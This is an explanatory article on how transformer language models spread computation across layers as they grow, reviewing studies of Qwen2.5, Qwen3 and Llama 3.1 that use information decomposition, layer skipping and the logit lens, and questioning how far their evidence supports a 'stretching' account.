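# How computation is distributed across layers as language models grow

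## Layers, relative depth and what it means to spread a computation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Nearly all are transformers, which process the text through a stack of similar blocks, called layers, one after another. Developers usually release several sizes of a model together, as a family with similar design and training data. The larger models in a family mostly have more layers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models (anyone can download the parameters), runs from 24 layers to 80, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

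Deeper models also tend to score better. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared 132 open base models on a public leaderboard and found that the number of layers still predicted the score after they controlled for other factors that grow with scale. This correlation doesn't show what the extra layers do. They might carry out steps that a shallower model has too few layers for, do the same work in smaller steps, or do little.

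### What a layer adds

A layer consists of an attention part and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions by taking, at each position, a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. The MLP then processes each position separately. Each layer passes one long vector of numbers per position to the next layer.

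Write $h_l$ for the vectors that enter layer $l$, $a_l$ for the output of its attention part and $m_l$ for the output of its MLP. For the Llama and Qwen models, Csordás and colleagues give the update as

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The plus signs in the last line matter most. A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it adds something to it. Applying the last line over and over, for a model with $L$ layers, gives

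$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

so the final vector is the original token embedding plus everything that every layer has added. The model normalises this total and multiplies it by an output matrix to get its prediction. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, a term for which Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

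Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, layer $l$'s contribution is $h_{l+1} - h_l$, a vector whose length and direction anyone with the weights can measure. This is also why an experimenter can skip a layer and still get sensible output, since the next layer receives the sum with one term missing.

The architecture would produce some decline in the relative contribution of late layers, whatever the model has learned. Csordás and colleagues point out that before training, each part of each layer adds a vector of the same expected length, because its input always has the same size. The sum of these vectors grows with depth, so a late layer changes the sum's direction less than an early one does. Training could compensate with larger weights in late layers, but most developers also use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which works against that.

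The Pythia models, which come up often in this literature, run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel rather than in sequence, so the MLP cannot use that layer's attention output.

### Why depth limits the number of steps

While a model computes one token, layer 20 can use what layer 19 added, but not the reverse. This also holds across positions, because attention in layer 19 receives only what earlier positions held on entry to layer 19. A calculation in which each step needs the previous step's result must therefore proceed upward through the layers, and $L$ layers provide $L$ rounds of attention and MLP. Results from later layers can return to the first layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters the first layer as new input. Models that reason in a chain of thought return results this way by writing out a sequence of intermediate steps.

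Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify the limit by breaking a network into elementary operations with at most two inputs each and counting the operations on the longest path from one readable token to the next. Adding up $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so a layer whose vectors have $D$ entries, working over $T$ tokens, needs on the order of $\log T + \log D$ steps, and a model with $L$ layers needs on the order of $L(\log T + \log D)$. For Gemma 3, an open-weight family from Google, their upper bound is 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, so the bound grows about 2.6 times while the parameter count grows 27 times. These bounds describe what the architecture permits, and a trained model may use far fewer steps.

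With more layers, a model could solve longer sequential reasoning problems, if it used the layers well. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study two problems that stand in for this kind of reasoning. One is recognising regular languages, which amounts to tracking a changing state through a string of symbols. The other is deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph, a model of chained inference. They prove that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for both. By their count, 32 layers suffice for strings of up to 107 symbols and graphs of up to 128 nodes, while 80 layers suffice for strings of 440,000 symbols and graphs of 2.1 billion nodes. That is roughly four more layers for each doubling of the string's length and two for each doubling of the number of nodes.

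So a modest number of extra layers could in principle make a very large difference. The proofs show that suitable weights exist under a simplified form of attention, but not that training on ordinary text finds them. However, when Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers only on regular languages, the models did need about the depth that the theory predicts.

A model can also compute for longer by writing intermediate steps. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a 2026 survey, treats a fixed number of layers and the lack of written intermediate steps as separate constraints on a model. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth, if allowed to write $T$ intermediate tokens, can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can solve. So a larger model's better reasoning need not come from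 longer computation inside each token.

### The usual picture of what happens where

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of how layers divide the work. Models in the study still make 72–95% of their original top predictions after one layer is removed or two neighbouring layers are swapped, with the exceptions concentrated near the first and last layers. From this and other measurements, Lad, Lee and colleagues propose that inference runs through four stages.

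Early layers perform detokenization, joining the fragments of a word or name into one unit. Attention in these layers falls mostly on nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues also found attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part) that gather the pieces of a multi-token word at its last piece, including one in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B. They regard the first layer as practically an extension of the embedding, since deleting it wrecks every model they tried. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) trace detokenization more closely in Llama2-7B. They use activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another to see its effect, and locate English detokenization in layer 1, where attention carries a signal from the earlier fragments and the MLP combines it with the last fragment.

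In the next stage, feature engineering, the model builds representations of meaning but makes little progress towards a prediction. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's activations as input, to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. They also applied the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix to see what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In the middle layers, the predicted distribution was still spread over many tokens.

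From about the midpoint on, that distribution narrows. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling, because many components each push the prediction towards plausible next tokens. Part of the evidence comes from the weights. Neurons whose output raises the probability of a particular set of tokens begin to appear around the middle and are densest about 85% of the way up. Residual sharpening, in the last layers, works by lowering the probability of particular tokens. Neurons that do this now outnumber those that raise the probability of particular tokens, and the MLPs write larger vectors than before.

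The measurements cover 16 models in five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. The designs are fairly varied, but the models are smaller than the ones that matter most for a question about scale. The Qwen2.5 models have 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the only model with 48 layers is GPT-2 XL, from 2019. Each boundary is also based on a different kind of measurement, so no single curve shows all four stages. The paper warns that the boundaries are approximate, that stages can overlap within one layer and that individual tokens may take other paths. Its 2024 abstract offered a "framework", but the abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), offers "a hypothesis", which seems about right.

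Models of different depth are usually compared by relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers, so that 0.5 is the middle of any model. This scale would be a poor choice if layer 10 did the same job in every model, however many layers came after it. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) gives some reason to think it is a good one. Wolfram and Schein compared which inputs each layer represents as close neighbours in 24 open-weight models. These neighbours changed from layer to layer within a model, but were roughly the same in corresponding layers of different models, as if one progression had been "stretched and squeezed" to fit each architecture. Similar representations don't establish that the models compute the same things, since two models could represent inputs alike at some depth and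 use them differently.

### Breadth and order

"Larger models spread reasoning over more layers" can mean several things, and an invented example helps to separate them. Suppose that in a 28-layer model, layers 8 to 15 do the work of combining two facts. Eight layers take part, which is the absolute breadth of the computation. They make up 29% of the model, which is its relative breadth. Now take a 48-layer model of the same family and imagine three different results for it:

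| Model | Layers that take part | Absolute breadth | Relative breadth | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers | 8 to 15 | 8 | 29% | 0.29–0.54 |
| 48 layers | 14 to 27 | 14 | 29% | 0.29–0.56 |
| 48 layers | 14 to 31 | 18 | 38% | 0.29–0.65 |
| 48 layers | 30 to 43 | 14 | 29% | 0.63–0.90 |

If the computation occupies layers 14 to 27 of the larger model, its absolute breadth has grown by three quarters and its relative breadth has not changed. The larger model uses more layers for the computation, but the same fraction of its total. If the computation occupies layers 14 to 31, both absolute and relative breadth have grown.

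Layers 30 to 43 give the same two breadths as layers 14 to 27, but the model now combines the facts in a region where, in Lad and colleagues' account, it should already be turning features into predictions. This is a change in layer-wise organisation, the order and relative position of the kinds of work that layers do. If the combining runs on to layer 31 and everything after it starts later, only the positions have changed, not the order.

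Researchers therefore have to specify whether they measured absolute breadth, relative breadth or the order of the stages, because a result about one does not settle the others. Effective depth, for example, is the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. Measuring it does not directly show how many of the earlier layers matter for a given task.

Counting layers has its own difficulty, which is that "takes part" needs a cut-off. Nearly every layer changes the answer a little. One way round this is to give each layer an importance $e_i$, for example the damage that skipping it does, and compute

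$$N = \frac{(\sum_i e_i)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

Four equally important layers give $N = 4$. Three layers with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give $1/(0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025)$, or about 1.2, which is close to 1 because one layer accounts for nearly all of the total. Dividing $N$ by the number of layers gives a version of relative breadth.

The studies of these models don't use $N$, but it illustrates how a plain count can mislead. If four of the 14 layers above the cut-off in the 48-layer model shared 90% of the importance equally, and the other ten shared the rest equally, $N$ would be about 4.9. If the eight layers of the smaller model were equally important, its $N$ would be 8. The larger model would then have more layers above the cut-off, but its computation would be more concentrated.

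A formula of this kind is only as good as the importance scores that go into it. If two layers can substitute for each other, skipping either one alone does no damage and both get a score near zero, even though the model needs one of them. $N$ also doesn't depend on the order of the layers, so it would be the same if the 14 layers were scattered across the stack.

### Parameters and layers do not grow together

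In Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the two model families that supply most of the evidence, a larger model is not necessarily deeper. The figures below come from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). The number of query heads per layer, which are the attention heads that look up information, roughly indicates how wide the layer is.

| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Query heads | Qwen3 model | Layers | Query heads |
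|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 14 | 0.6B | 28 | 16 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 12 | 1.7B | 28 | 16 |
| 3B | 36 | 16 | 4B | 36 | 32 |
| 7B | 28 | 28 | 8B | 36 | 32 |
| 14B | 48 | 40 | 14B | 40 | 40 |
| 32B | 64 | 40 | 32B | 64 | 64 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | | | |

Qwen2.5's 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so added layers cannot explain a difference between them. Its 3B model is deeper than either. The useful comparisons for depth are between the 7B model, the 14B model with 48 layers and the 32B model with 64. The step from 14B to 32B at least keeps the number of heads fixed. Qwen3 is less useful in the middle of its range because it has 36 layers at both 4B and 8B and 40 at 14B, and four extra layers give little room to see a computation spread out.

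Qwen3 also has two mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds 128 alternative MLPs and uses 8 of them for each token. The 30B model has 48 layers and the 235B model has 94. The 30B model is shallower than the ordinary 32B model, which has 64 layers.

Models in the same family usually differ in width as well as depth, and sometimes in training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a last phase of training in which the smaller models learn from the outputs of larger ones, while the larger models go through reinforcement learning. Comparing the base versions, from before that phase, avoids this problem. Still, nobody built these families to test the effect of depth, so a difference between two members has several possible causes.

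### Three things the extra layers might do

Csordás and colleagues ask whether deeper models compose more features into computations that shallow models cannot perform, or merely spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. The second possibility, called the stretching hypothesis, predicts that a computation that occupies 29% of the layers in a 28-layer model will occupy about 29% of those in a 48-layer model, at about the same relative depth and with its stages in the same order. Each layer of the deeper model would then take a smaller step. The deeper model may still perform better, because smaller steps can be more accurate.

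The added layers may instead do new work, such as drawing a further inference from an earlier result or processing the input in a way the smaller model doesn't. The old computation could then keep its eight layers, and its relative breadth would fall from 29% to 17%. The researcher should also find layers in the deeper model that match none in the shallower one. The results on log-depth transformers show that additional layers can do new work.

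Or the added layers may be redundant, contributing little beyond what the other layers do. A given computation would then also take up a smaller share of the model, but the model could do without the leftover layers.

These possibilities can occur together. A model might stretch its early stages, add something new in the middle and have redundant layers near the top, and the mixture might differ between arithmetic and factual recall. Stretching and redundancy are also easy to confuse in practice. If a deeper model does the same job in many small steps, removing any one layer does little harm, just as it would if that layer were useless. One way to tell them apart is to remove several layers at once, since the damage should add up if each layer did a small step but remain negligible if the layers were useless.

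## Heads that combine information in Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the stretching hypothesis for attention heads. They looked in three Qwen3 models for heads that combine information rather than pass it along, and found them over a broader range of layers in the 14B model than in the 4B model. Their explanation is that a deeper model "can distribute the same functional stage over more layers".

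If this held up, it would be fairly direct evidence for stretching. But the 14B model has only four more layers than the 4B model, and Zhang and colleagues judged the breadth from heat maps. The strength of the evidence from these maps depends on how each head is scored.

### Redundancy and synergy

The scores come from partial information decomposition, a way of dividing the information that two variables (the sources) carry about a third (the target). Information here means mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$.

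Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are fair coins that always land the same way, and $Y$ records how they landed. Either coin gives away $Y$ completely, and the second adds nothing to the first. The one bit about $Y$ is redundant. Now let the coins land independently, and let $Y$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (the logical operation XOR). Someone who sees one coin still has even odds on $Y$, while someone who sees both knows it. This time the bit is synergistic, since only the pair carries it. Information that one source carries and the other lacks is unique to that source. The general bookkeeping is

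$$I(Y;X_1) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1$$
$$I(Y;X_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_2$$
$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Researchers can estimate the left-hand sides from data, but the three equations have four unknowns, so the decomposition needs one more rule. Researchers disagree about which rule to use. Zhang and colleagues use the minimum-mutual-information rule, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(Y;X_1)$ and $I(Y;X_2)$.

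Every reasonable rule gives the same answer for the two examples above, but not when $Y$ is 1 only if two independent coins both land heads (AND). Each coin alone then carries 0.311 bits about $Y$, and the two together carry 0.811. The minimum rule treats the 0.311 bits as the same information in both coins, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. One could equally treat each coin's 0.311 bits as unique to that coin, which leaves only 0.189 bits of synergy, about 60% less. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, work through this example and prove that the minimum rule always gives the most synergy, and the most redundancy, of any decomposition without negative parts.

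### From head norms to a score

The procedure closely follows *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026). As a model answers a question, the researchers record the length (L2 norm) of each attention head's output vector at every generated token. This length, written $a(h_i, t)$ for head $h_i$ at token $t$, represents the head's activity, so a 200-token answer gives a series of 200 numbers for each head.

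They then take two heads and ask how much the pair of norms at one token reveals about the pair at the next token. If $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the two norms at token $t$, the quantity is

$$I(u_t, v_t;\; u_{t+1}, v_{t+1})$$

which goes by the name of time-delayed mutual information. The present now has two parts and so does the future, so an extended method, integrated information decomposition, has to split both. At either end, information may be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second or synergistic. Four possibilities at each end make 16 combinations, or atoms, and Zhang and colleagues use two of them.

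The composition score of a pair is the synergy-to-synergy atom, meaning information that only the two heads together carry at token $t$ and that again only the two together carry at token $t+1$. The preservation score is the redundancy-to-redundancy atom, information that both heads carry at $t$ and both still carry at $t+1$. Under the minimum rule, the preservation score works out as the smallest of four ordinary mutual informations,

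$$S_{\text{pres}} = \min\{I(u_t; u_{t+1}),\; I(u_t; v_{t+1}),\; I(v_t; u_{t+1}),\; I(v_t; v_{t+1})\}$$

so it is high when each head's current norm predicts both heads' next norms. The composition score is what remains of the total after subtracting the other 15 atoms. Finally, Zhang and colleagues average each head's two scores over all its possible partners and take the difference:

$$S_{\text{orient}}(h_i) = S_{\text{comp}}(h_i) - S_{\text{pres}}(h_i)$$

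A positive value marks a head as composition-oriented, and a negative value marks it as preservation-oriented. (With a single target, synergy minus redundancy would come out the same under every rule. With two parts on each side this is no longer so, and the choice of the minimum rule does affect the score.)

The 8B model has 36 layers of 32 heads, for a total of 1,152 heads and 662,976 pairs. The 14B model has 1,600 heads and about 1.28 million pairs. Zhang and colleagues scored all these pairs using each model's answers to ten questions drawn at random from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems.

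The name "composition" overstates what the synergy-to-synergy atom measures. The time step in the calculation runs from one generated token to the next, not from one layer to the next. If a head in layer 15 has a high score, its norm and its partners' norms jointly help to predict their norms one token later. The score doesn't show that layer 15 combined two facts supplied by layers 10 and 12, which would be useful to know when studying reasoning.

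The norm also leaves out the direction of the vector, where most of the content presumably is. If a head output vectors of the same length for a 7 and an 8, its series would look identical. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method. A less obvious problem is that Zhang and colleagues estimate all the information from correlations, treating the norms as Gaussian. If a later norm depended on two earlier ones as in XOR, the textbook case of synergy, every correlation would be zero and the estimator would find no information.

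Zhang and colleagues present the distinction only as an operational criterion. Their argument that it is related to reasoning depends on further experiments.

### What the maps show, and whether the region matters

In the 8B model, their main case, composition-oriented heads concentrate in the middle layers and preservation-oriented heads towards the two ends. They describe the composition-oriented region in the 4B model as early-to-middle. In the 14B model the region is also early-to-middle, but broader. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of head alternate across the intermediate layers, and Gemma 3 12B has a noisier pattern.

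All three Qwen3 models therefore have the same order, with a region of composition between outer regions of preservation. However, the composition region doesn't move steadily with size. It is in the early-to-middle layers at 4B, the middle layers at 8B, and the early-to-middle layers again at 14B.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different method to give a more detailed picture of the 8B model. It classifies heads by which tokens they attend to while the model works out the truth of logical expressions. Splitting heads are concentrated in the early layers. The middle layers contain many transmission heads, which gather information within one block of the expression and send it to the block's last token. Heads that retrieve the given truth values are most common from the middle into the late layers. Zhang and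 colleagues, by contrast, attribute sending information along mainly to the outer layers. The two accounts may be compatible, since a score computed from norms doesn't depend directly on where a head attends, but the heads in the middle layers don't all do the same job.

To test whether the middle layers contain abstract rules, Zhang and colleagues wrote sequences of words that follow patterns such as ABBA. They filled in the patterns from two vocabularies with no words in common, so "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same rule. Each input had two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third example. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on one vocabulary to recognise the pattern from what the layer adds to the residual stream, then tested the probe on the other vocabulary. In the 8B model, the probes were more accurate in the middle layers. In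 roughly the same layers, a second probe became worse at identifying the last word of the input, which suggests that these layers add more information about the pattern than about the particular words.

This is a sensible design, but the accuracy should be compared with 50% rather than the 17% expected from guessing among six patterns. The three-word prefix leaves only two possible patterns (ABB can become only ABBA or ABBB), so a layer could support 50% accuracy without using the two complete examples. Zhang and colleagues also compared how each layer arranges the sequences from the two vocabularies, and found the closest match in the middle layers. This test used patterns of both three and four words, so some of the match could come from sequence length.

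Zhang and colleagues report that the effect spans a "shallower depth range" in the 4B model than in the 8B model, and a broader one in the 14B model, the same pattern they report for the heads. They read both comparisons off curves and give no widths.

Next, they tested whole layers with a measure adapted from Csordás and colleagues. They skipped one layer, or removed its contribution from the input of a later layer, and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. In one version, they skipped the layer only while the model read the question and restored it for the answer, to test whether the layer's earlier output still mattered. They report that middle layers caused the largest changes in all versions, with a narrow sensitive band in the 4B model and a broader one in the 14B model.

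This result is in slight tension with Lad and colleagues' finding that deleting the first layer wrecks every model they tried. But Lad and colleagues used a different measure, the effect on predictions, and Zhang and colleagues say only that the largest disturbances "tend to" come from the middle. Perhaps the first layer is an exception, though it would help to have the numbers.

In their most telling experiment, Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads by orientation score, excluded those in the first and last layers, and disabled increasing numbers of the rest while measuring accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the most composition-oriented heads, slowest when they started with the most preservation-oriented ones, and at a rate in between when they removed heads at random. The main text shows this for Gemma3-12B-IT, the instruction-tuned version of Google's 12B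 model, but not for any of the Qwen3 models on which the claims about layers mostly depend. The appendix repeats the experiment on the three Qwen3 base models and Llama. In each of them, removing composition-oriented heads first reduced accuracy more than removing preservation-oriented heads first, and "typically" more than removing heads at random.

So the score does pick out heads that matter for solving maths problems, but it is less clear what it adds to a head's position. Composition-oriented heads are mostly in the middle layers, so removing them first means removing middle-layer heads first. If those layers matter more for arithmetic, accuracy would fall faster whatever the score measures. A random order that took as many heads from each layer as the ranked order did would have separated the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues drew their random heads from all the eligible layers.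 The experiment also provides no evidence about breadth, because the ranking mixes heads from different layers and the result is a single accuracy curve per model.

### Is the region broader in the 14B model?

When Zhang and colleagues discuss the head maps, they say that the same stage can occupy more layers in a deeper model. Later, when discussing layer-level scores, they write that the computation in a larger model can stretch over a "broader normalized-depth interval", which means it can also occupy a larger fraction of the model's depth. If growth simply stretched the computation, each stage would occupy more layers but the same fraction of the depth.

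They also attribute several of the 4B model's results to its having fewer layers, including the early position of its composition-oriented region and the narrow band in the layer interventions. But the 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers, with the same number of query heads in each, so any difference between them must have another cause. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does list a difference in design. The 4B model uses a single matrix both to embed tokens and to turn the final vector into a prediction, whereas the 8B and 14B models have a separate matrix for each. Whether this affects where heads combine information is unknown.

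The four additional layers of the 14B model could produce some broadening, and it is easy to work out how much:

| Layers in the region, 36-layer model | Same region stretched in proportion, 40 layers | All four added layers join the region |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (33%) | 13.3 (33%) | 16 (40%) |
| 18 (50%) | 20 (50%) | 22 (55%) |

Proportional stretching should widen the region by one or two layers, which would be hard to see by eye on a map with 36 or 40 rows, particularly when heads in the same layer differ. If the region is plainly broader in the 14B model, most of the broadening probably has another cause, possibly the model's greater width, training or chance.

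Chance is difficult to rule out with ten questions. Zhang and colleagues don't report the region's width in any model or include error bars. They could, for example, have counted the layers whose average score exceeds half the peak, then repeated the count on other samples of ten questions to see how much it varies. Each model also generates its own answers, so the 4B and 14B maps come from different texts, probably of different lengths.

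A more technical reason to distrust comparisons between models is that noise alone can change the balance between synergy and redundancy. In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) consider a target that is a fixed mixture of two sources plus noise, and vary only the amount of noise. By their formulas, synergy is 0.78 nats and redundancy 0.61 at the lowest noise level (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a hundred times the noise variance, synergy is 0.018 and redundancy 0.051. A score that subtracts redundancy from synergy would go from positive to negative, even though the target mixes the sources in the same way. Dividing by the total information doesn't solve the problem, because synergy and redundancy grow at different rates as the total grows.

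In a language model, the equivalent of less noise would be head norms that are more predictable from one token to the next. If the 14B model's norms were more predictable than the 4B model's, more of its layers might get a positive score for this reason alone. Zhang and colleagues standardise every series, but this only removes differences in scale. Liardi and colleagues propose comparing each result with results from random systems that have the same total information, but Zhang and colleagues report no such correction.

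The pattern also depends on which parts of the model are measured. The maps cover only attention heads. When Zhang and colleagues instead represented each layer by a single series, the norm of its MLP output, the 8B model shifted gradually from preservation in the earlier layers to composition in the later intermediate ones, with no distinct middle region. When they added the attention output to the MLP output before taking the norm, a distinct region reappeared, but in the intermediate-to-late middle layers. In the 14B model, the composition signal was spread widely across the interior with MLPs alone and became more concentrated when attention was included.

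The region's width and position therefore depend on which components are used in the calculation, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Riedl and Rosas (2026) make the same point about the method in general in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Theory doesn't determine whether the parts should be neurons, heads or layers, or which time step or redundancy rule to use, so they ask for robustness tests across these choices. The result for the outermost layers passes such a test reasonably well, since Zhang and colleagues report that these layers never have the strongest composition signal. The claim about breadth is less robust, because changing the parts alters the profile within a single model, and the shift could easily be larger than the one or two layers that stretching predicts.

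Comparing the 48-layer and 64-layer Qwen2.5 models would allow a better test. A region that covers 16 layers in the smaller model would cover about 21 in the larger one if it grew in proportion to depth, or 16 if the added layers did something else. A difference of five layers is still small, but a few hundred questions should be enough to measure it.

### The synergistic-core study

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the same norms and two atoms on 100-token responses to 60 short prompts, which ranged from correcting grammar to writing a poem. They ranked each model's heads by synergy and by redundancy, subtracted one rank from the other and averaged the result within each layer. By this measure, the middle layers were the most synergistic in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and also in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model for which they used experts (the alternative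 MLPs) instead of heads. They call this region the synergistic core, after a similar finding about the human brain.

Their study gives better evidence that models learn the pattern. In Pythia-1B, which has checkpoints available from throughout training, the hump in the middle layers was absent at the start and appeared gradually. If the architecture alone caused the hump, it should have been there from the beginning.

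They also have stronger evidence that the heads matter. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, more than adding noise to a random quarter, and adding it to the most redundant quarter reduced accuracy least. This experiment has the same weakness as Zhang and colleagues' ablation: the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers and the random ones are not. In another experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning while updating only half of its heads. Training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half, by about 1.4 standard deviations over five runs of each, and better results than training the redundant half, by about 5 standard deviations. They found no significant difference with supervised training on worked solutions.

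Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues plot models from different families on a common scale of relative depth, but they report no comparison between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, so their study offers no independent check on the effect of size. Their scores would also hide some differences between two such models, because the ranks only order heads within one model and each plotted curve is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If every head in a larger model were more synergistic but the order of the heads stayed the same, the curve would not change.

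## How many layers build on one another in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters

Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 28, 48 and 64 layers, a much wider range of depths than the three Qwen3 models cover. They measured each model's effective depth, the layer where it shifts from building features to refining the prediction, instead of judging its layers from a map. The effective depth ratio is the effective depth as a share of all layers.

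If a larger model spreads the same work as a smaller one over more layers, this ratio should stay the same. It should fall if the added layers are redundant and sit near the top. It should rise if the added layers build further features and refinement still takes the same number of layers.

The measures behind the number come from Csordás and colleagues, who worked them out mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta.

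### The change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues first compared what each layer adds, $a_l + m_l$, with what it receives, $h_l$. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is

$$c_l = \frac{(a_l + m_l) \cdot h_l}{\|a_l + m_l\|_2 \, \|h_l\|_2}$$

A cosine of zero means that the layer writes at right angles to the residual stream, which they interpret as a new feature. With a negative cosine the layer cancels part of what the stream holds, and with a positive one it strengthens it. (Comparing $h_l$ with $h_{l+1}$ would be less useful. That cosine is often close to 1, because the vectors in a transformer all point in broadly similar directions.)

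In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in roughly the first half mostly write new directions or cancel old ones, while later layers mostly strengthen what is already there. The length of the layers' contributions relative to the stream also drops sharply near the middle and stays much lower until the last few layers.

The architecture alone makes each layer's relative contribution decline only gradually, so a sharp drop must come from training. In an untrained model, the residual stream's length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, so the relative contribution would fall by about 1% between layer 40 and layer 41.

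The cosine describes what a layer writes, but not whether any later layer uses it. To find that out, Csordás and colleagues skip the layer. They run a text through the model once as normal, then again with layer $s$ skipped at every token up to some position $t_s$. At the tokens after $t_s$, layer $s$ works as usual. They then take a later layer $l$ and compute how much its contribution at those tokens has changed:

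$$E(s,l) = \max \frac{\|\Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l\|_2}{\|\Delta_l\|_2}$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is what layer $l$ adds in the normal run, and $\bar\Delta_l$ is what it adds in the second run. The maximum is over texts and positions. A value of 0 means layer $l$ adds exactly what it added before, and a value of 1 means the change is as large as the original contribution. A separate measure, $\|y - \bar y\|_2$, gives the change in the output probabilities.

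The test looks only at later tokens because skipping a layer at the current token also removes that layer's direct contribution to predicting the next word, which could matter even if no other layer built on it. A change at a later token can only come from attention to the altered results.

When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, they found that these layers mattered across all predictions but had minimal effect on predictions for later tokens alone. They conclude that the second half is important for the current prediction, but that its layers work mostly independently of one another.

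The test somewhat favours early layers. What layer $s$ writes at one token can reach a later token only through attention in a layer above $s$. The last layer has no layer above it, so it always scores exactly zero, and the layers just below it have few layers above them to carry their output to later tokens. But the 45th of 80 layers still has 35 above it, so this bias can't explain why the effect is already weak just past the middle. Taking the maximum is a separate weakness, because one unusual text can set the score.

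The last of the main measures is the logit lens, which turns $h_l$ into the prediction

$$p_l = \text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(h_l)\, W_{\text{out}})$$

where $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output matrix. Csordás and colleagues compare $p_l$ with the model's actual prediction in two ways. One is the KL divergence, $\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over tokens $v$, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The other is the share of the five likeliest tokens that the two predictions have in common. The results agree with the skipping test, in that the second half of the model mostly brings the predicted distribution closer to its final form.

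They also replaced a token's vector, at one layer, with an average vector that carries no information about that token. If this changes the answer, the answer still depended on the token's vector at that layer. On an arithmetic question and a two-step factual question, this replacement had little effect in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. By then, the model had apparently moved the relevant information to the position where it gives the answer.

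Csordás and colleagues consider it wasteful for a model to use half of its layers to match a distribution, since only the top few tokens matter for most tasks. But pretraining rewards a model for matching the whole distribution of text, so the layers that refine this match serve the training objective.

### The same change in smaller and larger models

The 8B version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, and the 405B version has 126. Csordás and colleagues found the sharp drop near the middle of both, at about layer 16 in the 8B model and layer 63 in the 405B model. The larger model has about four times as many layers before the drop, and they still make up about half of the model. These positions are approximate because they are read from curves, but if the early work took a fixed number of layers, the drop in the 405B model would also come at about layer 16, near the bottom. The published version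 of the paper adds OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and reports the same overall pattern.

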